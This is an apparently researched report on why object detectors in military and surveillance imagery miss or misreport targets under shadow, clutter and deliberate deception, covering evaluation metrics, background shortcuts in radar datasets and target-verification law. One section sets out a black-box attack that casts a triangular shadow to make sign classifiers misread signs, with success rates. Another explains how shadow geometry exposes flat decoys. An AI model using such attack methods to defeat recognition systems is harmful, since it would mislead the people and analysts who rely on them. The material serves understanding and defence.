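# How shadows, clutter and deception mislead object recognition in military and surveillance imagery

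## How object detectors work and the ways they err

Object recognition software finds and names vehicles, ships, weapons, people and other objects in military and surveillance images from satellites, aircraft, drones and fixed cameras. Defence engineers have long called this field automatic target recognition, and the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* also applies the term to border monitoring, the protection of buildings and airport security. Most such systems, like those in the Pentagon's Project Maven, help analysts by sorting through more imagery than people could watch and marking what an analyst should check. The central component is the detector, a program that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "tank", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Detectors become less reliable when shadow covers part of an object, when the rest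 of the scene (the clutter) resembles it, when the view differs from those in the training images, or when someone has deliberately altered the scene.

### What each kind of image records

An ordinary camera records reflected sunlight. Its images show colour and fine texture, but it needs daylight and a clear line of sight. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit depending on their temperature, so it works at night. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, some parts of a vehicle may be much hotter than the ground and others colder, while much of the body matches the background. The vehicle may therefore not appear as one clean bright shape in a thermal image. Exhaust can also heat the ground nearby, which makes the vehicle's outline harder to determine.

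Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) illuminates the ground with its own pulses of energy and records how much comes back. The pulses have wavelengths of roughly a centimetre to a metre and pass through cloud. The sharpness of a radar image depends on the length of the antenna relative to the wavelength. According to figures in NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, a satellite radar working at 5 cm would need an antenna about 4,250 metres long to reach a resolution of 10 metres. SAR avoids this by combining the echoes that a short antenna collects at successive points along its flight path. Brightness in the image shows the strength of the echo, not colour or heat, and the image has a grainy pattern called speckle. Steep objects can appear to lean towards the sensor. Ground that the beam does not reach appears black because, as the Alaska Satellite Facility's *Common questions and answers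 about Synthetic Aperture Radar* explains, no signal returns from it.

### From pixels to reported boxes

Given an overhead drone photograph of a vehicle park, a detector computes candidate boxes from the pixel values, often thousands for a single image, with many over the same vehicle. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the usual output, in which each box has a list of class probabilities and the largest decides the class. For example, a box with 0.80 for "lorry" and 0.15 for "tank" is classed as a lorry. Vehicles in overhead images point in all directions, so the boxes are often tilted to fit them.

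The next step removes duplicates. *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) describes a version for tilted boxes, in which the program first drops every box whose score is too low. It then compares the remaining boxes in pairs and deletes the lower-scoring one wherever two overlap by more than a set limit. Upright boxes around two lorries standing side by side at a slant overlap heavily, so the program may delete a real lorry as a duplicate. Tilted boxes reduce this risk. Some newer "end-to-end" detectors learn to output one box per object and skip this step.

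The program discards any detection that scores below a set threshold, either before or after it removes duplicates, depending on the design. With a threshold of 0.5, the analyst sees no box around a lorry that scored 0.49, even though the detector computed one.

Detection, in the narrow sense, establishes that something is there and where it is, while classification identifies what it is. Traditional military systems used separate programs for the two tasks. The first flagged anything unusual, and the second rejected the clutter and classified the rest. Many current detectors do both in one pass, but the distinction still helps in tracing errors. Classes also vary in specificity, from "vehicle" through "tank" to "T-72". Even the most specific class leaves some questions unanswered, such as who operates the vehicle, since both a hostile army and a NATO member may field the T-72.

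An armed force must judge separately whether it may attack a detected object. The law of armed conflict limits attacks to military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the object's legal status, and confirming that this object is the one the force will strike. Sari points out that rocket launchers are military by nature, but the force must still establish that the object a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. A classifier can help with that, but it helps much less when an ordinary building or lorry has become a military objective only through its use. According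 to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), such cases depend on contextual cues that a general target profile captures badly. The duty to verify also applies when software only proposes a target and a person decides, a situation Wolf examines in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*.

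### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss is a real object that the detector does not report. A false alarm is a report of an object that is not there. A misclassification is a real object assigned the wrong class. Error counts depend on each test's conventions, some of which leave out the failures that matter most in war. *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions tests that do not count a miss when the target was mostly obscured or lay under camouflage netting, so the resulting detection rates omit much of the effect of concealment. In video, a single rock mistaken for a target can count as one false alarm or as 30 per second, depending on the convention.

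To score a detector, evaluators first match its boxes to reference boxes that people have drawn. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a reference box is 20 by 10 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but sits 5 pixels too far along the longer side, they share 150 pixels and together cover 250, so the IoU is 0.6. That meets the common threshold of 0.5 but not the stricter 0.75. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), a benchmark of drone images with tilted boxes, uses both thresholds.

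Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. For example, suppose an image contains five lorries and a detector outputs six boxes. The boxes with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30 are on lorries, and those with scores of 0.80 and 0.45 are on a shed and a container. The fifth lorry has no box.

| Threshold | Boxes reported | Correct | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
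|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Lowering a detector's threshold recovers missed lorries but also adds false alarms. Recall, the share of real targets found, is therefore not enough to judge a detector, since a program that reported a target at every pixel would miss none.

Average precision condenses the whole trade-off into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025), a comparison of detectors for X-ray security screening, obtains this curve by varying the threshold. In the example, each lorry detected adds 0.2 to recall. Precision is 1.00 at the first and second lorries, 0.75 at the third and 0.67 at the fourth. It counts as 0 for the fifth, which is not detected at any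 threshold. The area is 0.2 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0), or about 0.68. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over all classes. If the same detector reached 0.48 on tanks, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.58. For mAP50, a box must have an IoU of at least 0.5 to count, while mAP50:95 averages the results for minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95. Many papers give both as percentages.

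A single mAP figure combines different kinds of error. If a detector calls a tank a lorry, the mistake counts twice, as a missed tank and as a false alarm for lorries. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 15 types of military vehicle. Their lenient and strict mAP figures differed by only 2.4 to 6.6 points, from which they inferred that the boxes were well placed and that extra training data had mainly improved the naming of similar vehicles. They could not read this directly from the mAP figures, and they recommend breaking errors down by type.

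mAP also doesn't determine which threshold to use. It is calculated over a range of thresholds, but a user in the field must choose one, as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) observes. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding dangerous rip currents in beach imagery, does this by trying several thresholds on images set aside for the purpose and keeping the one with the best F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. That suits a beach, where a swimmer may drown if a rip current is missed. A force that might fire on a false alarm could reasonably give precision more weight. In either case, the threshold is chosen using one set of images and may produce a different balance of errors on new ones.

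### Learning from labelled images

The network inside a detector is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses images in which people have marked the objects and labeled their classes. A training program runs some of these images through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows with the gap between the network's output and these labels. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with the next images. Fokkinga and colleagues made 80 passes through their training images, starting with weights already trained on large collections of general pictures. They used 150 other images to pick the best version of the network and 449 more to test it.

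The loss measures only whether the output matches the label, so it doesn't favour a tank's turret over the sand under its tracks as a reason for the answer "tank". If every tank in the training images stands on sand and every lorry on tarmac, weights that respond to sand can lower the loss as well as weights that respond to turrets. Training may settle on either or on a mixture, and a model that relies mainly on the surroundings has learned a background shortcut. Test images from the same source share the coincidence, so the test score stays high. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe such models as producing the most likely prediction given their training data, which is why their errors can look senseless to a person even though they follow from how the models work.

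### Why military training images are scarce and one-sided

A large and varied collection of images would remove many such coincidences, but armed forces seldom have one. They restrict access to operational imagery, and photographing every vehicle from every distance and side in every setting is too expensive or impossible. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists what aerial collection requires: flight hours, a test site, foreign military vehicles, their drivers and a ground crew. Gathering the data is often the main expense of developing a system.

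Fokkinga and colleagues used 959 photographs from the web, 360 of them for training. Their detector reached an mAP50 of 62.9 with 8 real images per class and 83.1 with 24. A detector trained only on 2,250 renderings of 3D vehicle models scored 26.6 on real photographs, but adding the same renderings to the 24 real images per class raised the score to 87.9. The renderings were thus a useful supplement to real images but a poor replacement for them, which fits the advice in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) to add synthetic images to existing training sets only with great caution. Because the photographs were mostly close-ups, the scores are weak evidence of how well a detector would find a small, half-hidden vehicle far below a drone.

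Radar researchers have an even narrower supply of images. Many rely on MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of military vehicles. In its standard test, as *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes it, a model learns ten vehicle classes from 3,671 images taken at a depression angle (the sensor's angle below the horizontal) of 17 degrees and is tested on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. The images show the vehicles from almost every compass direction, but the training and test depression angles differ by only two degrees, and only two of the ten classes include variants of the vehicle. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) still uses the same split. It also points to a weakness of SAMPLE, a smaller set that pairs real radar images with simulated ones. SAMPLE's simulations closely match the actual vehicles,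 while a vehicle in the field may differ a good deal from any 3D model on file.

Existing images also reflect what armed forces once found useful to collect, so they may include many overhead views and few from other angles. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a consequence in the news report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had received slanting views of a single surface-to-surface missile. When given near-vertical views of several missiles from another sensor, it was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. His account is a spoken summary that doesn't give the number of images. The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, so the account doesn't show which change caused the poor result.

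### Errors by accident and errors by design

The Air Force program's failure was accidental. Sun, weather, terrain and gaps in the training images produce errors of this kind, and Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that some of them are both inevitable and impossible to foresee in the disorder of a conflict. Other errors result from deception, which is any deliberate change to a scene meant to cause a miss, by concealment, or a false alarm, by a decoy. An opponent can also corrupt the training data, a risk that Afina and Grand-Clément raise in *Bytes and Battles* alongside the shortage of military data. The ICRC, in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, considers AI systems particularly prone to failure where opponents try to deceive them.

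Errors caused by ordinary conditions such as shade need different tests from errors caused by deception. A tester with enough ordinary scenes can estimate how often shade leads to a miss, provided that later scenes resemble those in the test. An opponent can search for a change that fools the detector and repeat it, so the error rate under deception can be high even if the rate on ordinary scenes is low. The detector's output may not show which kind of error occurred. A lorry in deep shade and a lorry under a net may both score below the detection threshold, and in either case the analyst receives an image with no box.

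## Shadows in photographs and radar images

A lorry parked behind a building is dark in a photograph if the building blocks the sun. In a SAR image, it is dark if the building blocks the radar beam, wherever the sun is. Shaded ground in a photograph still receives light from the sky and nearby surfaces, so an object there is dim but visible. A lorry entirely in radar shadow returns no echo, so it does not appear in the SAR image.

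*A+D Net* (Le, Yago Vicente and colleagues, 2017), which describes a program that finds shadows in photographs, models the brightness of a point as R(kD + E), where R is the share of light that the surface reflects, D is the direct sunlight and E is the light from the surroundings. The factor k is 1 in full sun, close to 0 in the core of a shadow, and somewhere between in its blurred margin. The paper defines a shadow's strength as the average brightness just outside its edge divided by the average just inside. In its examples, one very dark shadow has a strength of 4.16 and a faint one has 1.15.

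### Length and direction

On level ground, the length of a shadow is the height of the object divided by the tangent of the sun's elevation (its angle above the horizon). A vehicle 3 m high casts a shadow of 8.2 m when the sun is at 20 degrees and 1.7 m when it is at 60 degrees. For radar, the depression angle replaces the sun's elevation. The same vehicle casts a radar shadow of 11.2 m at 15 degrees and 3 m at 45 degrees. Even the change from 17 degrees in the training images of the MSTAR radar set to 15 degrees in its test images lengthens this shadow from 9.8 m to 11.2 m.

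Shadows cast by the sun point away from it and move through the day, whereas radar shadows point away from the radar, so their direction and length depend on the flight path the crew chooses.

The formula can also be reversed to find an object's height by multiplying the length of its shadow by the tangent of the angle. *Radar shadow detection in SAR images using DEM and projections* (2013) adds the condition that the ground must be level or its shape known. This condition matters most at low angles. If the ground falls away from the radar at 5 degrees, a 3 m vehicle viewed at a depression angle of 15 degrees casts a shadow that covers 16.6 m on a map. An analyst who assumed level ground would calculate a height of about 4.5 m.

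### How sunlight shadows cause errors

Shade reduces the difference in brightness between an object and the ground around it. Suppose a camera records brightness in proportion to the light it receives, on a scale from 0 to 255, and a sunlit vehicle measures 150 against ground at 180. A shadow that divides brightness by 4.16 lowers those values to about 36 and 43, reducing the difference from 30 levels to 7. Random variation in the camera's readings shrinks less, so it can blur the vehicle's outline. *SARU* (Bo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for removing shadows from overhead images, attributes a sharp rise in missed vehicles to this loss of contrast.

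The border of a shadow is also a strong edge, and it may have the shape of an object. With the sun at 45 degrees, a shipping container 2.6 m high and 12 m long can cast a shadow 2.6 m wide and 12 m long, which is about the outline of a bus seen from above. Where the edge of a building's shadow crosses a vehicle, it divides the roof into a bright piece and a dark piece, neither of which has the vehicle's shape.

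A detector may include the shadow in the box it draws around a vehicle. If a vehicle 3 m wide and 3 m high is seen from directly above, with the sun shining across its side at an elevation of 45 degrees, the shadow doubles the width of the box. The intersection over union (IoU) with a correct reference box then drops to 0.5, the usual minimum for a match. At 20 degrees it drops to 0.27, so an evaluator would record a false alarm and a miss even though the detector had found the vehicle.

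Long shadows can also make neighbouring vehicles look joined. If two such vehicles stand side by side 2 m apart with the sun at 20 degrees, the shadow of one covers all the ground between them and reaches about 2.3 m up the side of the other. With no bright gap between the vehicles, the detector may draw one box around both, or two stretched boxes that overlap so much that the program deletes one as a duplicate.

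Descriptions of these errors are easier to find than counts. Bo and colleagues don't say how many more vehicles detectors miss in shade. *Learning Based Shadow Detection in Aerial Imagery Using Automatic Training Supervision* (Ufuktepe, 2021) also describes vehicles and pedestrians becoming hard to detect and track once they enter the shadow of tall buildings or trees.

*A Smart, Efficient, and Reliable Parking Surveillance System with Edge Artificial Intelligence* (2020) compared car detection in different weather, using a single camera 25 to 30 feet from ten parking spaces. The software detected cars less accurately in sunshine than under cloud or in rain. Accuracy was lowest in fog, at 85.7% on weekdays. In the sunny images, a car's shadow changed the appearance of both that car and the cars beside it, and a fence's shadow sometimes fell across several cars at once. These images also contained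 reflections from the sun, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shadow, and a camera that close is a poor substitute for a drone. A better test would be to photograph the same vehicles from the air in sun and in shade and count the misses in each condition.

### Recognising vehicles by their radar shadows

In a radar image, the shadow can help to identify a vehicle. The echo comes mainly from surfaces that face the radar, while the shadow follows the vehicle's outline as seen from the radar, including its height. In work presented at the 2018 IEEE Radar Conference, Heiligers and Huizing masked parts of the MSTAR images to test how much a network can learn from that outline. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) gives their accuracy as 97.2% with only the vehicle visible and 77.0% with only the shadow. Guessing among the ten classes would give about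 10%.

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues obtained a much lower figure from the same set of images in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*. They trained a network on whole images, on which it reached 98% accuracy. When they blacked out everything but the shadow in the test images, accuracy fell to 16%. The network still recognised 80% of the D7 bulldozers and 48% of the ZIL lorries, but no more than 8% of any other class.

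Training probably accounts for much of the gap between 77% and 16%. Shaya describes Heiligers and Huizing's method as training on segmented images, so their network had probably been trained on isolated shadows, while the network Belloni and colleagues used had not. Belloni and colleagues' masking also put a dark shadow on a black background, which erased most of its outline. The 77% is therefore the better guide to how much information a shadow contains, and the 16% shows how little of that information one ordinary network could use when given only the shadow.

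Belloni and colleagues also ran the opposite test and blacked out only the shadow. Average accuracy fell to 65%, with large differences between classes:

| Vehicle | Whole image | Shadow blacked out | Shadow only |
|---|---|---|---|
| D7 bulldozer | 100% | 15% | 80% |
| BRDM-2 armoured car | 99% | 13% | 3% |
| ZIL lorry | 97% | 74% | 48% |
| T-72 tank | 97% | 94% | 0% |
| All ten classes | 98% | 65% | 16% |

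Filling the shadow with black removed only the faint grain inside it and left its outline as a hole in the surrounding clutter, so the second column does not measure the shadow's full value. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a sensitivity to unnaturally pure black. Belloni and colleagues recognise that the fill resembles real shadow and suggest replacing it with values typical of the clutter. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) filled the gaps with faint noise rather than black and attributed 20% to 33% of the credit for correct answers to the shadow, depending on the network.

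A network that relies on shadows can fail when the depression angle changes. A vehicle that casts a 9.8 m shadow in a training image taken at 17 degrees casts only a 3 m shadow at 45 degrees.

### Checking an object against its shadow

Shadows can also help check a detector's results. Many structures in satellite images resemble vehicles, so Hu and Davis, in *Vehicle Detection with Context*, used the shadow and the appearance of the nearby ground to test each candidate. *Shadow Casting Out Of Plane (SCOOP) Candidates for Human and Vehicle Detection* uses the data recorded with each drone image to work out how the ground is tilted and which way shadows should fall, which narrows the search for people and vehicles.

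The same reasoning can expose a flat decoy. A tank painted on the ground or on a sheet has almost no height, so it casts no shadow. An opponent can paint a shadow too, but it will be right for only one position of the sun. A painted shadow 8.2 m long matches a tank 3 m high when the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon. When the sun rises to 60 degrees, a real tank's shadow would be 1.7 m long and would usually point in a different direction. An analyst who knows the time and place of the image can calculate the correct length and direction. Paint casts no shadow in a SAR image, whatever the time of day.

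Comparing an object's shadow with the one a real tank would cast cannot by itself settle whether the object is a tank. Real tanks cast no distinct shadow under thick cloud, and a building's shade can hide a tank's shadow. An inflatable decoy of the right height and shape casts a matching shadow. Training a detector only to match labels also does not require it to make this comparison, so its designers must add the comparison as a separate step or leave it to the analyst.

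A shadow with no visible object to cast it may mean that someone has hidden the object. The laser scanners on self-driving cars record an empty region, or shadow, behind anything that blocks the beam, and this region may remain even if an attacker removes the object's own points from the scan. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022), a program looked for such regions in 7,480 recorded driving scenes and matched them to 98.4% of 10,426 objects near the car. It also had a false positive rate of 11.9%, from obstacles that matched no labelled object. These figures come from ordinary traffic scenes, in which nobody was trying to stop shadows from revealing objects.

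### Shadows cast on purpose

An opponent can also use a shadow to deceive a classifier. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with traffic signs. The researchers simulated a triangular shadow on a photograph of a sign by reducing the lightness of the covered pixels to 43%, the average they had measured in 400 photographs of real shadows. A search program then moved the triangle's three corners, submitted each version to the classifier and favoured positions that lowered the confidence score for the correct sign, until the classifier misidentified it. This is a black-box attack because the program needed the classifier's scores but not its weights.

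The search succeeded on 98.23% of the American signs in the test and 90.47% of the German ones, after an average of about 91 and 127 attempts. With fainter shadows, which reduced lightness only to 70%, the success rates fell to 72.71% and 66.73%.

Zhong and colleagues then used a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on a real 25 mph sign and filmed it while moving closer. The classifier was wrong in all 220 frames and labeled the sign 35 mph in 95.91% of them. The researchers had drawn the box around the sign by hand in every frame, so the experiment didn't test whether a detector could find the sign. In a simulation of a fixed card under a moving sun, timed for 8:30 in the morning, the errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes, depending on the sign. The attack needs one strong source of light, and the attacker can't directly choose the classifier's wrong answer.

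*Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) later extended the method to Street View photographs of real signs. Work on overhead images has used other kinds of alteration. For instance, *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) changed the surface pattern and shape of simulated vehicles but not their cast shadows.

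The success rates for signs are a weak guide to how well shadows would work in overhead images, because a vehicle, unlike a sign, moves and turns under the shadow. The panel that casts the shadow would also often appear in the image, where an analyst could notice it.

### Removing shadows before detection

One remedy for shade that hides vehicles is to brighten it before the detector runs. Bo and colleagues built a system that first maps the shadows in an image and divides the image into small patches. It then compares each shaded patch with the seven nearest sunlit patches and adjusts its brightness, giving more weight to sunlit patches with similar colour and texture. This takes about 1.3 seconds for a 512 by 512 pixel image.

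The first step, marking the shadows, can also introduce errors because a dark vehicle can look like a patch of shadow. If the program marks the roof of a black car as shadow, the next step may brighten it towards the colour of the road and so erase the car the detector was meant to find. The shadow maps had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.86 and 0.90 with the reference maps of two test sets. A version that used only colour scored 0.73 on the second set.

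Bo and colleagues ran a vehicle detector on images processed by several shadow-removal methods. Methods based on generative networks, which learn to produce a plausible sunlit version of the scene, blurred the vehicles and made detection worse. One of them, RS-GSSR, had the best or joint-best scores for matching shaded ground to the sunlit ground beside it, so restoring brightness well does not guarantee better detection. Bo and colleagues found that their own method kept the vehicles sharp, but they support this with example images rather than counts of vehicles found and missed.

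Even perfect shadow removal discards evidence, because an analyst could have used the shadow to calculate a vehicle's height or recognise a flat decoy. It is safer to run the detector on both the original and the brightened image and keep the original for the analyst, although this takes more computing and probably produces more false alarms.

Training can reduce the problem without altering the image being classified. Zhong and colleagues retrained their sign classifiers with a random shadow added to every training image. The share of deliberate shadows that the classifiers withstood rose from 1.73% to 40.93% for American signs and from 9.53% to 25.57% for German ones, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. Most attacks still worked but needed several times as many attempts.

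Processing cannot reveal the ground inside a radar shadow, and any vehicle a program drew there would be invented. To see that ground, the operator has to image it again from another direction or at a steeper angle.

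## Clutter and reliance on the background

Clutter is everything in an image other than the objects sought, so what counts as clutter depends on the search. A parked lorry is clutter when the targets are tanks. Clutter can cause a false alarm by resembling the target, or a miss by hiding it. It can also cause errors when a network uses it to identify the target, which is called a background shortcut.

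### False alarms when targets are rare

Suppose a search of satellite images turns up 1,000,000 candidates that resemble vehicles, but only 50 are vehicles. A detector that reports 90% of the real vehicles and wrongly reports 0.1% of the other candidates gives the analyst 45 true reports and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 45/1,045, or about 4.3%.

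In general, precision equals pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of candidates that are real, d is the share of real ones that the detector reports, and f is its false-alarm rate on the rest. If the same detector examines a vehicle park where 50 of 1,000 candidates are vehicles, it again makes 45 true reports but only about one false one, for a precision of 98%. A precision figure from test images full of vehicles therefore doesn't apply to open country. For half the reports in the wide search to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0045%, about 22 times lower.

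Because a higher threshold would also lose real vehicles, designers often add further checks instead. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, 1993) describes a radar system with three stages. A prescreener picks out candidates. A discriminator then measures their texture and rejects natural clutter, and a classifier compares the remainder with stored patterns to reject man-made objects that are not targets. If later stages kept 95% of the true reports in the wide search and rejected 95% of the false ones, the analyst would receive about 43 true reports and 50 false ones. That rejection rate is hard to reach because the false alarms that pass the early stages look most like vehicles.

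Another check is to require several detectors to agree. In *Investigations Into Image Interpretability For Machine Learning*, a 2023 briefing from the US research organisation MITRE, Taylor, Noboa and colleagues counted a car in overhead photographs as detected only if at least two models found it. On a test set of 167 cars, this method found 133, missed 34 and produced 5 false alarms (precision 0.964, recall 0.796).

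### Hidden objects and the signal-to-clutter ratio

Many of the 34 misses were probably cars that were hard to see. When Taylor and colleagues counted only the 145 cars they classed as visible, the same detector's recall rose to 0.917. They conclude that clutter mainly affects the false-alarm rate, while occlusion, where something covers part of the target, affects detection.

Clutter and occlusion were only weakly correlated in one study's images (about 0.10), so one accounted for around 1% of the variation in the other. Clutter had almost no correlation (−0.03) with people's ability to identify the targets. However, most of the images had a middling level of clutter, and a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. Clutter is also hard to measure. A program that rated the clutter level of images from the shapes in them was right 73.3% of the time on average.

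The signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR) is the usual measure of how well an object stands out in a radar image. Li and colleagues define it as 20 log₁₀(T/C), where T is the average brightness of the target's pixels and C is that of the clutter. A vehicle with an average brightness of 120 on grass with an average of 30 has an SCR of 12 decibels (dB). If the vehicle moves to rougher ground with an average of 60, the SCR drops to 6 dB.

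Because the SCR uses averages, it can be the same for an evenly grey field and a dark one with a few bright posts, although the posts are more likely to cause false alarms. The vehicle's measured signal can also include echoes from other objects. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared radar images of one SUV on bare soil, at a factory and in woodland. At the factory, buildings and roadside trees cast radar shadows that could weaken the vehicle's echo. In the woodland, echoes from nearby trees fell on the same part of the image as the vehicle, an effect called layover, and brightened it, so a high SCR there may come from a tree.

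*Foliage penetration study using adapted SAR algorithm for munitions* (2021) tested how much of a vehicle must be visible for a program to identify it. The researchers degraded growing shares of the target and shadow pixels in images from the MSTAR radar set. Once they had degraded about half, the program became much worse at identifying the vehicle and its orientation. But when they left a border of the original clutter around the vehicle, results stayed artificially good with 50% to 90% of the pixels degraded, apparently because the program was matching the ground.

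### The ground around the MSTAR vehicles

Liu and colleagues count more than half of studies on radar target recognition as still using MSTAR, which dates from the 1990s. Each standard image covers a square 38.4 m on a side. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists the vehicles as 4.1 to 9.5 m long and 2.3 to 3.6 m wide. Even a vehicle with the greatest length and width would fill only about 2% of the image. Nearly everything else is grassland, and most of the public images come from a single location.

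The height, density and water content of grass all alter its radar echo, even when the grass looks uniform to a person. If each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground while the aircraft collected both the training and the test images, a model could identify the vehicle from the patch in both. Whether this happened is uncertain, because the collection details that might explain the pattern are not public.

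Researchers have warned about the problem for two decades. Shaya traces the warnings to 2004 work by Schumacher and Rosenbach, which found that several recognition methods scored high on MSTAR because the training and test images shared clutter. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network on clutter alone, and it reached over 40% accuracy, more than four times the rate of guessing.

Belloni and colleagues also blacked out the clutter in test images given to a network trained on whole images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it reached with the vehicle blacked out. Like their shadow tests, this shows what an existing network uses. Training a new network on masked images would instead show how much information about the class each region contains.

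### Hiding the vehicle or the background

Shaya trained new networks in this way, with two controls. In the background-only control, a blank square covers the vehicle in every training and test image. In the target-only control, everything outside the square is blank. The square is the same size in every image, so it can't reveal the size of the vehicle. Each network was a ConvNeXt-Small already trained on ordinary photographs. Each figure below is the average of three training runs.

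| Test | Whole image | Vehicle hidden | Background hidden | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The 73.3% accuracy was for a square that covered the central 96 by 96 pixels of a 128 by 128 image and left a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide. A smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels gave almost the same accuracy, 74.9%. The smaller square reaches only 9.6 m from the vehicle's centre, and a vehicle 3 m tall casts a radar shadow 11.2 m long at the test angle of 15 degrees, so the tip of the shadow could have revealed the class. The larger square hides nearly all of such a shadow, yet accuracy barely fell, so most of the information must lie in the clutter itself.

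The 98.5% is weaker evidence that the vehicle alone is enough, because the visible square was 19.2 m on a side and even the largest vehicle would fill less than a tenth of it. The 97.2% that Heiligers and Huizing obtained by cutting out the vehicle along its outline is stronger evidence. A network can learn to recognise these vehicles from either the vehicle itself or the ground, and we can't tell which it has learned from a score of 99% on whole images.

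ATRNet-STAR, a much larger dataset, was meant to be harder. Liu and colleagues imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene (city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil) at four depression angles. Because they also placed the vehicles off-centre in the images, the position of the blank square might itself identify the vehicle. Shaya tested this by giving a network only a map of which pixels were hidden. It reached 5.2% accuracy, about twice the rate of guessing but far below 63.3%, so position explains little of the result.

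How the benchmark splits its images probably explains more. Its ordinary test puts a random 70% of all images into training. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations (combinations of the orientation in which it sends and receives waves), so four images show the same vehicle on the same ground. Shaya trained the masked networks on 28,800 images. If both the split and that selection were random image by image, about two thirds of the test images shared a view with at least one training image. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they seldom moved the vehicles, because moving them took time and money. A network trained on images with the vehicle hidden may therefore have recognised particular patches of ground.

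### A change of scene

ATRNet-STAR also has a test without this overlap, in which the network trains on sandstone and bare-soil scenes and is tested on city, factory and woodland scenes. In Shaya's experiment, accuracy on whole images was 96.8% for held-out images of the training scenes and 22.8% for the new scenes. With the vehicle hidden, the figures were 75.6% and 6.9%, so what the network had learned about the ground was almost no help in the new scenes.

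Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background had been leading the network to wrong answers in unfamiliar places. Accuracy rose in all three scenes, from 23.9% to 32.5% in the factory, from 22.2% to 30.2% in the city, and from 20.0% to 23.9% in the woodland.

These 8 points are a small part of the loss. A network that saw only the square around the vehicle scored 94.7% in the training scenes and 30.8% in the new ones, so something other than the background outside the square must account for most of its decline. Some of the decline may come from clutter inside the square, which was 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle was only 45. Occlusion and layover also change the image of the vehicle itself, which masking the background cannot correct. Liu and colleagues suspected background interference when networks did badly on this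 test. Shaya's result confirms that the background contributes, but its full share remains unknown.

*SARATR-X* (2024) describes a network that learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images before any training on vehicle classes. Shaya found that this network relied on the background more than ConvNeXt did, although its earlier training on radar images might be expected to help it separate vehicles from terrain. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR, against 73.3% for ConvNeXt, and 67.5% against 63.3% on the ordinary ATRNet-STAR test. With whole images the two networks were practically equal. In the new scenes SARATR-X scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% with the background hidden.

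Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more. The higher scores show only that it can extract more from the background when it has nothing else to learn from. A network trained on whole images might not use all of that information. The new scenes offer a more direct comparison. Hiding the background there helped SARATR-X by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt by 8.0, a small difference. Shaya suggests that filling in radar images teaches a network the texture of terrain, but has not tested this. The comparison also covers only one way of training each network.

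### Dividing the credit between regions

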